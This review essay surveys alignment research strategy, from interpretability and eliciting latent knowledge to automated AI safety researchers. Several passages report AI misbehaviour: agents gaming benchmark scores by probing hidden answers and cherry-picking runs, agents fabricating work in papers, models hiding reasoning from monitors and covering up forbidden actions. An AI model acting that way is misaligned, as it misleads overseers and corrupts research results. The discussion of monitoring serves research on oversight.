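Anyone who relies on a proxy task risks not noticing when it stops tracking the goal. In an example from Nanda and colleagues, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would score perfectly on a benchmark full of them and fail on a model that deceives strategically. They recommend regularly looking for ways the task and the goal could diverge, trying the method on different data, and changing the task when necessary. They regard this as one of the main uses of a North Star. But it depends on the same judgment that people hoped a precise task would replace, and the score will not drop when the task stops tracking the goal.

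Changes in the models can also weaken a method. Reading a model's written reasoning solved the shutdown puzzle in 2025. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported in December that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI had found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers may therefore need to replace the simplest method just as catching the behaviour becomes more important.

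Richard Ngo objected to the whole style of planning. He wrote that it is nearly impossible to give a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. A researcher who considers only plans that should produce results within ten years might never start on such a theory. Ngo also worried that the purpose of a task could drift. Stopping models from acting differently when tested could be a step towards fixing misaligned models, but it could become a way of producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

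Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected work may produce the most important insights, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it there should be. Their claim is about what the next researcher should work on. They think curiosity-driven work is already over-represented because so many researchers enjoy it, though they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online catalogue of safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full time. Nanda and colleagues add that a researcher can stay on a hard problem and still change approach every two weeks.

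Rohin Shah, whom Nanda and colleagues credit with influencing their approach, answered Ngo that the great majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work. He listed several lines of research that he thought could make the difference between catastrophe and safety, though they would not necessarily let anyone know beforehand that the problem is solved. Ngo wants research that would. Their disagreement is partly about the lack of a final test in alignment. Knowing that a method works before relying on it matters a great deal if developers will have only one attempt at some stage, but a collection of methods that each lower the risk may be enough if they can keep correcting mistakes.

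Some problems also have no good proxy yet. Future models might reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and Nanda and colleagues consider detecting deception in such models extremely important. But they are too unsure what the models will look like to study the problem productively, so they usually recommend waiting for better examples. The history of test recognition partly supports this advice. But waiting is riskier if the first good example appears in a system that is already dangerous, or if preparing for it would take longer than the time left.

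### The case for full understanding

Robert Wiblin reported in his introduction to an interview with Nanda that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead". Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, disagreed. He published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* four days after the DeepMind proposal, arguing that researchers should still try to understand neural networks completely, although he accepts that this may be impossible.

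Gao's first reason is that the same behaviour can fit several explanations, especially if a model might be scheming. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each experiment gives a little information, and the picture may be misleading. A programmer who switches to a proper debugger can discover several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects very capable AI to look very different from current models. Someone who knows why an alignment method works can better predict which changes would break it than someone who has only seen it work.

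Gao agrees that a field makes little progress if it can't measure how good its work is, and he proposes to measure understanding directly. In one test, researchers predict a feature's activity using only a written explanation of when it becomes active. They then replace the real values in the model with these predictions and check whether the model's performance drops. Another test concerns a circuit, the set of components that supposedly produces some behaviour. If the circuit fully explains the behaviour, the behaviour should persist when researchers remove or scramble everything else.

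The strongest versions of these metrics that Gao and others can think of give every existing method a score of zero. Such a metric sets a goal but can't show which of two methods is closer to it, so researchers use weaker versions for now and move to stricter ones as methods improve. This is a reasonable answer to the problem with autoencoder scores, because each stricter test rules out more ways of being wrong. But Gao acknowledges that researchers have little incentive to work this way, since meeting a stricter standard may produce a result that looks no more impressive than an older one. He thinks the field has to learn to value rigour more.

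As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's explanations of simple behaviours with one from a well-known 2022 paper. The earlier explanation used more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 channels, and it left out another major part of the network. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trains new models designed to be easy to interpret, whereas the earlier paper studied an existing one. Gao guesses that the techniques can be extended to existing models. He hopes eventually for an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model of 2018, from which researchers might learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

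One commenter asked what full understanding would mean, since a model absorbs more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. If it means only that a person could answer any particular question given enough time, they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer before they could be certain of it. They could settle for good evidence, but even that is hard to get, because networks tend to compensate when researchers disable a part, which hides what the part was doing. And if good evidence is enough, the commenter saw little reason to call the approach ambitious instead of pragmatic. The commenter did like most of the research Gao described, and thought much of it more likely to apply to very different future systems.

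Another commenter defended Gao by arguing that pragmatic methods may work only up to a point. If developers use a signal from inside a model to correct the model, they encourage changes that hide the signal as well as changes that remove the problem. Someone who understood the cause of the problem could correct it directly. This is plausible, but nobody has yet understood a frontier model well enough to try.

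The two camps disagree more about how to judge projects than about which projects should exist. Nanda and colleagues would judge ambitious work by what it achieves on practical tasks, and Gao by how strict a test of understanding it passes. An interpretable GPT-1 would be a major success by Gao's standard but might not help with any current safety problem. The choice between these standards depends largely on how much time the field has. Nanda and colleagues want work to pay off within about ten years and put particular weight on the next two to five, while Gao's plan involves understanding a series of small models first.

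### What had changed by late 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team had for years pursued a complete account of how models work. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is that a complete account has proved difficult to reach, but most of his reasons concern new needs. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate activations into text, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

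The ambitious side also gained an argument from Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire. He contends that superposition was the wrong explanation for the famous puzzling neurons in the early image model. Almost no neurons in the model's last layer seemed interpretable at first, but 99–100% of them were after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data. He claims that researchers can now understand most neurons in language models of up to trillions of parameters. If so, they can study networks directly, and much of the work on untangling them with autoencoders was unnecessary. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work during talks with Goodfire.

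Some of the evidence is again a loss score. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raises its loss by only 2.9%. On the illustrative curve used above for autoencoders, raising the loss by 2.9% from 2.00 would make the model perform like one trained with less than a third of the computation. As testingthewaters also notes, reverse engineering was supposed to help people anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. In a suitable proxy task, researchers would therefore use their account of the neurons to predict what a model will do on inputs unlike any they have studied.

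## Working on problems that cannot yet be stated well

When a problem has no good proxy task, Nanda and colleagues usually recommend waiting for better examples. Other researchers think the central problems of alignment are all of this kind, and that somebody has to work on them anyway. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025) tried to do so for about ten years, then wrote a guide for others, *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) He wrote it quickly and offers no evidence for his advice. He doesn't urge anyone to take up the work, because he thinks stopping the development of more capable AI is more important and raising human intelligence would be a better investment.

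### Questioning assumptions and breaking designs

Benson-Tilsen tells newcomers to assume that they have accepted other people's answers to many important questions, often without noticing. Some of this is unavoidable, but it does the most harm on background questions that determine what a person investigates, because people can work within an assumption for years and then have too much invested to start again. He advises newcomers to find and doubt these assumptions, including ones that hardly look like assumptions, such as what a concept is. He also warns against superficial doubt. People often ask "alignment to what?" because it is the easiest thing to question, and asking it lets them avoid hearing what someone more experienced is trying to tell them.

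The main exercise is to take a complete design for a safe and useful AI system and find the fundamental reason it can't work. A beginner might break five designs, do something else for a while, then break one or two of their own invention and some from the literature. Benson-Tilsen thinks people should do this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. He recommends whole designs because people who work only on components don't learn to notice "shell games", in which the difficulty keeps moving to a part of the design they aren't looking at. For example, a planning system and its overseer may each look fine alone, because the planner is safe as long as the overseer checks its plans, and the overseer is reliable as long as the planner never tries to fool it.

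Benson-Tilsen advises researchers to draw a much broader conclusion from each failure than the evidence supports, such as "no design can work unless it does X", and then try to refute it. For example, someone who has studied a chess program and found it too simple to teach them much about minds should ask whether the same is true of anything that isn't much like a mind. Many of these conclusions will be wrong, but he thinks a wrong hypothesis is better than none. Trying to refute them is essential, though, as another of his examples shows. A person who finds studying neurons too indirect a way to understand human minds considers extending that conclusion to interpretability. If they accepted the broader conclusion without trying to refute it, they would be dismissing a whole field because of one disappointing project in another.

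His notes to mentors differ from most advice on supervision. He recommends giving motivated students firm but very abstract guidance, so that they can develop their own way of thinking. For example, a climbing coach might suggest trying a wider range of methods rather than tell a climber where to put a foot. He also says mentors should avoid telling students to trust a particular person's answer to a key question, because the students may learn to trust *somebody* on every such question. Nanda's exercise of predicting a mentor's answers carries a similar risk, because a student can pick up the mentor's mistaken assumptions as fast as their good judgment.

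Benson-Tilsen expects people who follow his advice to have less funding and fewer jobs, mentors and collaborators, because outsiders can't easily see why the most important problems matter. They can make up for some of this by doing more conventional work on the side, and he advises them to keep the option of leaving. He would rather someone decide the sacrifices are too great than take a loosely related job and convince themselves that it addresses the hard part.

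### When to start with the hardest part

A related piece of advice is to start with the part of a plan most likely to make it fail. If a plan requires solving problems A, B and C, and C turns out to be impossible, the time spent on A was wasted, even if progress felt steady. The figures below are invented to show how much the order of work can matter.

| Problem | Time needed to find out | Chance of a solution |
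|---|---|---|
| A | 6 months | 90% |
| B | 6 months | 80% |
| C | 12 months | 20% |

The plan has a 14.4% chance of working whatever the order. But a researcher who goes from A to C, and stops at the first failure, will spend on average

$$6 + 0.9 \times 6 + 0.72 \times 12 \approx 20.0 \text{ months.}$$

One who goes from C to A will spend

$$12 + 0.2 \times 6 + 0.16 \times 6 \approx 14.2 \text{ months.}$$

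After a year, the researcher who began with A has probably solved both A and B and may feel that the plan is nearly finished, but its chance of working has risen only to 20%.

If the problems are independent, the researcher can minimize the expected time by dividing the time each one takes by its chance of failure and working from the lowest ratio to the highest. Here the ratios are 60 for A, 30 for B and 15 for C. If A took only one month, its ratio would be 10, and it should come before C even though it will almost certainly succeed.

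A should also come first if solving it shortens the work on C enough. If solving A cut the time needed for C from twelve months to six, the order A, C, B would take about 12.5 months on average, less than starting with C. In this example, A has to save a little over four months on C to be worth doing first. Other problems, such as making chatbots harder to misuse, are worth solving whether or not the larger plan succeeds. Wentworth's complaint about researchers who flinch from hard problems applies to people who choose A for none of these reasons.

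The calculation also assumes that a year's work on C will settle whether C can be solved, which is often untrue of an ill-posed problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a solution exists and, if one does, a 40% chance that a researcher finds it within a year. Multiplying these gives the 20% in the table. But after a year of failure, the chance that a solution exists has fallen only to 37.5%. The researcher can't tell whether C is impossible or just hard, and might keep deciding to try for another year until their career is over. Wentworth's critics had this kind of persistence in mind.

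People also disagree about which problem is C. In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, argued that it is the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will spread rapidly to many new areas, while whatever kept it aligned during training will not. He usually compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, but once people became clever enough, they invented contraception.

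Soares reviewed about a dozen proposals and thought most would not deal with this problem even if they succeeded on their own terms. Training AI systems to be truthful, for example, leaves open how to keep them truthful after the turn. He saw splitting AI into many narrow services as an attempt to avoid the problem. He approved of Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions even though he expected it to fail, because it would solve a large part of the problem if it were right. He said he would feel much better if there were a hundred fairly independent attempts of that kind. If they were fully independent and each had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63%.

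This test is useful because it separates a project's relevance from its chance of success, but its results depend on Soares's view of what the hard problem is. He wrote most of the other researchers' lines himself, in imaginary dialogues, and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them. His theory is also hard to check in advance. Some people told him they would change their minds if language models were oddly bad at ethical questions. He replied that his theory doesn't predict this, and that he doesn't expect much more evidence before the turn than people already have.

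### Builder and breaker

The best-known worked example of breaking proposals comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, and concerns eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem that Alice gave up on in Wentworth's story. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after a series of actions. A planning program then searches for actions that lead to a future that looks good to people. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. To predict the video correctly, the system may need to represent that the cameras no longer show the truth. The problem is how to train it to report such facts.

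To study this, the researchers play a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker tries to describe a case where it would fail. The builder might start with a "reporter", an extra component that answers questions about what is going on, and train it on cases where people are sure of the answers. The builder hopes the reporter will learn to translate what the predictor has computed. The breaker points out that it might instead learn to predict what a person watching the video would say. In the training cases that person is right, so an honest reporter and one that imitates people would give the same answers, and training would not favour the honest one. Their answers would differ only when the video fools the person, which is when developers most need the honest answer.

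The builder could respond by giving people better tools or AI assistants so that they can label harder cases. The breaker would reply that some kinds of tampering would still fool these better-informed people, and that the reporter could learn to imitate them. Christiano and colleagues worked through a series of such improvements and argued that none of them solved the problem. This led them to a narrower difficulty called ontology identification. The predictor may represent the world in terms of atoms or something stranger, and nobody knows how to train a reliable translation into terms people use. *ARC's first technical report* describes the center's main contribution as a range of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem is hard.

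This game does not require a metric. A proposal fails if someone can tell a plausible story in which it leads to disaster, even if the story is unlikely. Christiano liked this standard partly because it is fast, since thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice. It also lets researchers work with very simple imagined systems without guessing what future AI will look like. He would count finding an algorithm that nobody could break as a success, though people would then have to build and test it. A convincing account of why every algorithm must fail would be a lesser success. In 2021 he put the chance of finding an algorithm that at least seemed to work at 25–50%.

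The breaker can also be wrong. One of Christiano's stories involved an AI system that made its predictions by simulating the world atom by atom. This turned out to be impossible, because the simulation would have had to include the computer running it. He had to find a more realistic version before he could use the story against the proposal. Filling in the details of a story exposes contradictions, although it doesn't test the story against the world.

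The rules don't define exactly what makes a story plausible, and Christiano considered this one of the main reasons to doubt the method. He pointed out that cryptography began in a similar way. Early researchers asked for a story about how somebody might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. The comparison is encouraging, but cryptographers could write down the whole system they were studying, and nobody can write down every relevant fact about the world in which an AI system will act.

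In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski treats the game as cooperative. The builder is responsible for not missing a good plan, and the breaker for not accepting a bad one. A useful counterexample rules out as many similar plans as possible. Demski judges whether the game is going well by the breaker's objections. A breaker who thinks a plan is hopeless should object to its central idea. If they can only raise a fiddly technical point, the plan may be good enough to be worth stating more exactly. Over many rounds, words such as "agent", "values" and "optimization" keep coming up, and the players find that they can't judge a plan without defining them. This helps researchers find out which definitions they need.

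Like Benson-Tilsen, Demski suggests playing with whole plans first. Alignment researchers have a familiar list of subproblems but no agreed plan for combining the solutions, so someone who picks one subproblem can't be confident that solving it will be useful.

One commenter objected that the builder-breaker game can lead researchers away from reality. Suppose the builder proposes rewarding an AI agent for approaching diamonds, and the breaker says that the agent might come to value the reward signal instead. The players may then drop the idea and design something much more complicated to avoid a speculative danger. The commenter would rather run experiments to learn when the agent comes to value diamonds. Demski answered that the builder is free to make that argument, and that a good player returns to rejected ideas when the alternatives no longer look better. Players may still be tempted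 to avoid experiments, because inventing another story is quicker than running one.

Soares raised a different objection to ELK. He thought that after the sharp left turn, the AI system might form concepts that the reporter could no longer interpret. A reporter capable enough to interpret these concepts would itself need aligning. Soares therefore thought that ELK, which another leading researcher had chosen as a central problem, assumed the central problem away.

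### What became of the work on ELK

ARC held a contest for proposals on ELK. Longterm Wiki's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK)* reports that the contest received 197 entries and awarded $274,000, but that prizes of $50,000 and $100,000 went unclaimed. One participant guessed that at least a hundred people had engaged with the problem, and quite possibly more than five hundred. This participant got most of the benefit from seeing the builder and breaker at work, but had some sympathy for the worry that so much attention to one problem had reduced independent thinking about others.

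The center's current work starts from the same concern, that a system could look good on every test for the wrong reasons. Its researchers want to estimate how often a network would do something catastrophic by analysing the network itself, because a dangerous behaviour may be too rare to appear in any sample of its outputs. They call such an estimate "mechanistic". Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, illustrates the idea with prime numbers. Let $\lambda(i)$ be $+1$ if $i$ has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number. To estimate the average of $\lambda$ over the numbers up to $2^{30}$, someone could check $m$ of them at random and calculate

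$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{checked } i} \lambda(i).$$

If 60 out of 100 checked numbers came out even, this would suggest that about 60% of all the numbers do. The method assumes that the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones. A mechanistic estimate starts instead from an argument that even and odd should be equally common, and that the result for one number says nothing about the result for another. The checked numbers then count only for themselves:

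$$\frac{1}{2^{30}}\sum_{\text{checked } i} \lambda(i).$$

This gives almost exactly 50%. The argument could be wrong, but the estimate does not assume that unseen cases are like the seen ones, and a deceptive model would exploit that assumption.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have turned part of this aim into a well-defined problem. For a given kind of network, they look for a method that uses a network's weights to estimate its average output. Averaged over networks with random weights, the estimates must be at least as accurate as those from sampling with the same amount of computation. The researchers have a method that beats sampling for one simple kind of network, and the center has opened a public contest to improve on it. This conceptual work has now met Ngo's demand for code or a theorem, though it took experienced people several years.

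The rest of the aim is much less settled. The contest uses networks with random weights, whereas the danger comes from trained ones. The researcher says that ideas about the structure networks acquire in training are still half-baked, that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example, and that continued failure here would be "a huge red flag". Nobody has stated precisely what it means for a network to produce a good result for the wrong reasons, and even "mechanistic" has no clear definition. ARC could therefore fall into the streetlight effect itself, spending years improving its estimates for random networks without learning how to handle trained ones.

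Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he puts the chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%, and thinks ARC's work is the most promising single backup. The plan assumes that every regular behaviour of a network has an explanation, which he thinks very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, to which he gives less than even odds. He puts the chance of reaching the most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. Even so, he thinks the next few years' work might lower the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%, which he considers exceptional value for one project. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, an estimate that few people working on ill-posed problems can give.

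### Does solving visible problems hasten the danger?

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) gives a different reason for working on obscure problems. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily see that it matters, and illegible if it is hard to understand or easy to overlook. He expects leaders to hold back an AI system while a legible problem looks unsolved, but not to wait for a solution to a problem they haven't grasped. Someone who solves a legible problem may therefore bring the release forward and leave less time for the illegible ones. Dai concludes that solving legible problems has low or even negative value. He considers making an illegible problem legible almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution.

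A problem can be legible without being well defined. Anybody can see why it would be bad for an AI system to deceive its users, even if researchers can't agree on a test for deception. ARC's estimation problem has an exact test, but its importance would be very hard to explain to a minister. Dai's list in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* includes the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy if people rely on them for safety research, and people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good. He found it hard not to feel some hopelessness about making all the problems on the list clear to the people who need to understand them.

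The argument depends on how willing leaders are to wait. Suppose an AI system has two problems, one legible and one not, and each independently carries a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is unsolved at release. If leaders will release the system in five years whatever happens, solving the legible problem by then lowers the total risk from 36% to 20%. If they would have waited until the legible problem was solved, solving it sooner leaves the risk at 20% and gives people less time to notice the other problem.

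Several commenters doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, despite the model's tendency to recognise tests, is a milder example. Cases like these weaken Dai's claim that legible work is harmful. They also weaken his case for making problems legible, because leaders who go ahead despite a problem they understand may not stop for a newly explained one. But researchers and funders also tend to neglect illegible problems, and explaining a problem could lead them to work on it or fund it even if no leader acted differently.

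The best reply to Dai is that easier problems can be prerequisites for harder ones. Dai attributes this reply to Christiano, who defended his work from 2017 to 2020 on training models from human feedback in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In Dai's version, people may need to learn to align current models before they can align much more capable ones. But the easier work can also bring dangerous systems closer. If research on human feedback brought them two years closer, it gained time only if it saved more than two years of work on the harder problem. Dai questions how much the easier work helps, and asks whether even less legible problems would be better targets. Christiano doesn't think that progress in training from human feedback is automatically progress in alignment.

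Measurable experiments can also make obscure problems visible. Anthropic's "sleeper agents" paper showed a possible failure in a form that people could examine without following a long argument. Benson-Tilsen thinks most current alignment research hardly counts as alignment research, but he values experiments that make the risks clearer to other people. He thinks the best such work may matter more than alignment research itself, because it could help slow the development of dangerous AI. On this view, someone who wants to help with an illegible problem might do well to look for a clear way to demonstrate it. Dai would add that they should consider moving to another problem once this one is legible.

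### Telling progress from confusion

Someone who spends two years thinking about what values are may end up with a real insight or only a private vocabulary, and without a success criterion they may not be able to tell which. A commenter on *Eli's shortform feed* called the lack of feedback in alignment greatly exaggerated, saying that people could get good feedback by making and breaking proposals but don't put in the effort. Benson-Tilsen's test is whether a researcher can doubt a favourite idea thoroughly enough to find the reason it fails. He tells people to notice when they are secretly hoping an idea is good because it would bring them recognition or funding. *Productive mistakes, not perfect answers*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that even a flawed approach is progress if it produces better tools and ideas.

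These signs are much better at revealing failure than success. Once someone has found a counterexample, other people can check it. A proposal that nobody has broken may be sound, or the critics may not have looked in the right place. Suppose that one proposal in a hundred is sound, and that a good critic finds the flaw in 90% of the others. Only about 9% of the proposals that survive will be sound. If a second critic, equally good and fully independent, also fails to break a proposal, the chance that it is sound rises to about 50%. If both critics learned the subject from the same people and share the same assumptions, the second critic's failure raises that chance by much less. This is probably the best argument for Benson-Tilsen's advice against deference, since a field that has to rely on critics needs them to make different mistakes.

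Disagreements in this kind of research can be harder to settle than those in higher mathematics, though some people compare the two because mathematics advances even when only a few specialists can judge an argument. Mathematicians can usually agree in the end on whether a proof is correct, but Soares and Christiano, who had both thought about alignment for years, couldn't agree on whether ELK touched the hardest part of it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith likewise separates conceptual work from alignment research that people can check with experiments or formal methods, and considers the conceptual work harder to evaluate.

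Benson-Tilsen can't point to an example of the research he is asking for. In the comments on his guide, he compares the task to reaching the moon starting with the technology of ancient Greece. In his analogy, most current alignment research is like drawing better sketches of the moon as seen with the naked eye, and most work on agent foundations is like mathematicians following their interests, who would eventually arrive at calculus but take far too long. He supposes that some other approach would work within decades, but says that neither he nor, as far as he knows, anyone else has found it.

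There is hardly any evidence on whether his methods produce good researchers. He says his success as a mentor is unknown. He has suggested to about ten people that they take an ordinary job, spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch, and do more if they get somewhere. He doesn't know whether this worked for any of them. He and at least one other person reached MIRI by a similar route, but their jobs had little to do with AI safety. He guesses that people who take safety jobs tend to adopt their employer's views and lose the energy for independent work.

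A commenter pointed out that the ability to do this research is hard for others to recognize. Somebody with a rare talent for it may have to spend years on conventional projects before anyone will trust them with a harder one, which could put off experienced people from other fields. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was a big problem and had no solution. He thought the obvious way to test people would be to pay newcomers to investigate alignment afresh for one to four years. That would be expensive for everyone involved, and somebody would still have to judge whether the newcomers had made progress.

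## Which problems people should take when AI can do well-defined research

Minsky noted that a machine could in principle solve any well-defined problem by trying candidates until one passed the test. AI agents make this practical for some research because they try plausible ideas instead of every possible one. Suppose one idea in a hundred works. A person who tries ten has about a 10% chance of finding one that works, while a team of agents that tries 300 has about a 95% chance. The clear test that helps a beginner learn from mistakes also lets an AI system discard failed ideas with little effort.

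The extra attempts help much less if the test is unreliable. When good ideas are rare, most of the ideas that pass such a test may be bad, and trying more ideas doesn't change that proportion. The same may be true of proposals that have survived only one critic. The quality of the test matters more as attempts become easier to make.

### Automated researchers with a score to improve

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described an experiment at Anthropic on an open alignment problem. The problem is how to train a strong model when its only supervisor is a weaker one, as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The researchers measured success as

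$$\text{score} = \frac{s - w}{c - w},$$

where $w$ is the weak model's accuracy, $s$ is the accuracy of the strong model trained under its supervision, and $c$ is the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on the correct answers. If $w$ were 60% and $c$ were 80%, a score of 0.23 would mean an accuracy of 64.6%, and a score of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a task that involved predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Their best score was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings on a forum, reached 0.97 within five days for about $18,000.

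The agents also gamed the score. They couldn't see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose. They also trained models from many random starting points and kept the ones that scored best by luck. On a coding task, they ran the programs they had been asked to judge. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

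The agents could tune their methods against the test itself, so how well the methods transferred is better evidence than the 0.97. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they applied it badly, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular data and models.

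In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made the test harder to game. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five agents tried to improve results on several benchmarks at once, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. The agents never saw the test examples, and the researchers kept one further benchmark hidden.

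The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. They beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures and also worked on larger models. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not generalize. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

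For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the best score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

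More surprisingly, giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help. In the April experiment, assigning each agent a different, vague direction had helped a lot, because without one they soon converged on a few approaches. The two results suggest that specific human ideas for solving a well-defined problem may already add little. But people chose the ten failures and set up the tests.

### How much people still direct

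OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work.

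The agents still needed a lot of help, especially with more complex tasks. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, though this may partly reflect what researchers asked them to do. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, OpenAI reported in November that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

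OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time. If well-defined tasks take half the time on a project and agents make them ten times faster, the project takes 55% as long as before, and the remaining work accounts for 91% of that time. Someone who is good only at the well-defined tasks would have much less to contribute.

### Research that is hard to check

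Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* sorts research by how people can evaluate it. For "number-go-up" work, they mainly check whether a metric improved. One of his examples is getting weak models to supervise strong ones, the problem Anthropic gave its agents a year later. In "normal science", such as biology, people also have to judge whether an experiment was useful and what it means, but they can correct those judgments with further experiments or mathematics. For "conceptual research", they can do little except think and argue. Carlsmith puts philosophy and the original work on ELK in this category.

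Research can require a lot of thought without being conceptual in Carlsmith's sense. Relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count because physicists could test its predictions. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research. He worries more about conceptual research, because people have often failed to agree on what is right. He thinks automated experiments could help there too. For example, researchers could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them.

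A commenter on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* thought it underestimated how much ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking. The commenter had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would confirm both figures, so to resolve the conflict, someone has to suspect that one experiment isn't measuring what its authors think it is. Carlsmith answered that if an AI system suggested this, people could probably test it. The commenter replied that people can check a flaw an AI system points out, but not its assurance that a paper has no flaws.

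Leaving the hard-to-check work to people does not solve the problem. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues focus on tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what to measure and how to divide effort between research directions. They argue that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no AI system was trying to sabotage it.

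### Is the gap closing?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Part of the evidence is an experiment by Kapoor's group at Princeton. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*, the group gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers submitted to a leading conference. The system had six days and $3,000 of computing for each question.

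The researchers who wrote the original papers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. The system ran hundreds of experiments and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on hypotheses too early, failed to go back when a method didn't work, and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant little. Two papers are a small sample, and some experts thought tighter controls would have prevented some of these mistakes.

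*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports a larger test with a similar result. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for follow-up research, with conditions that a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

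A numerical goal does not guarantee success either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the agents had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars of computing. Short training runs probably helped in Anthropic's April experiment, where each run took less than two hours.

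Some evidence suggests that the gap is closing. Huxiu mentions that a system from Sakana AI wrote three papers for a conference, and that reviewers scored one highly enough for acceptance. Kapoor considers peer review an unreliable measure of quality, so his group asked the original authors instead. OpenAI found that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, including on longer tasks, but it could count only tasks whose outcome it could determine.

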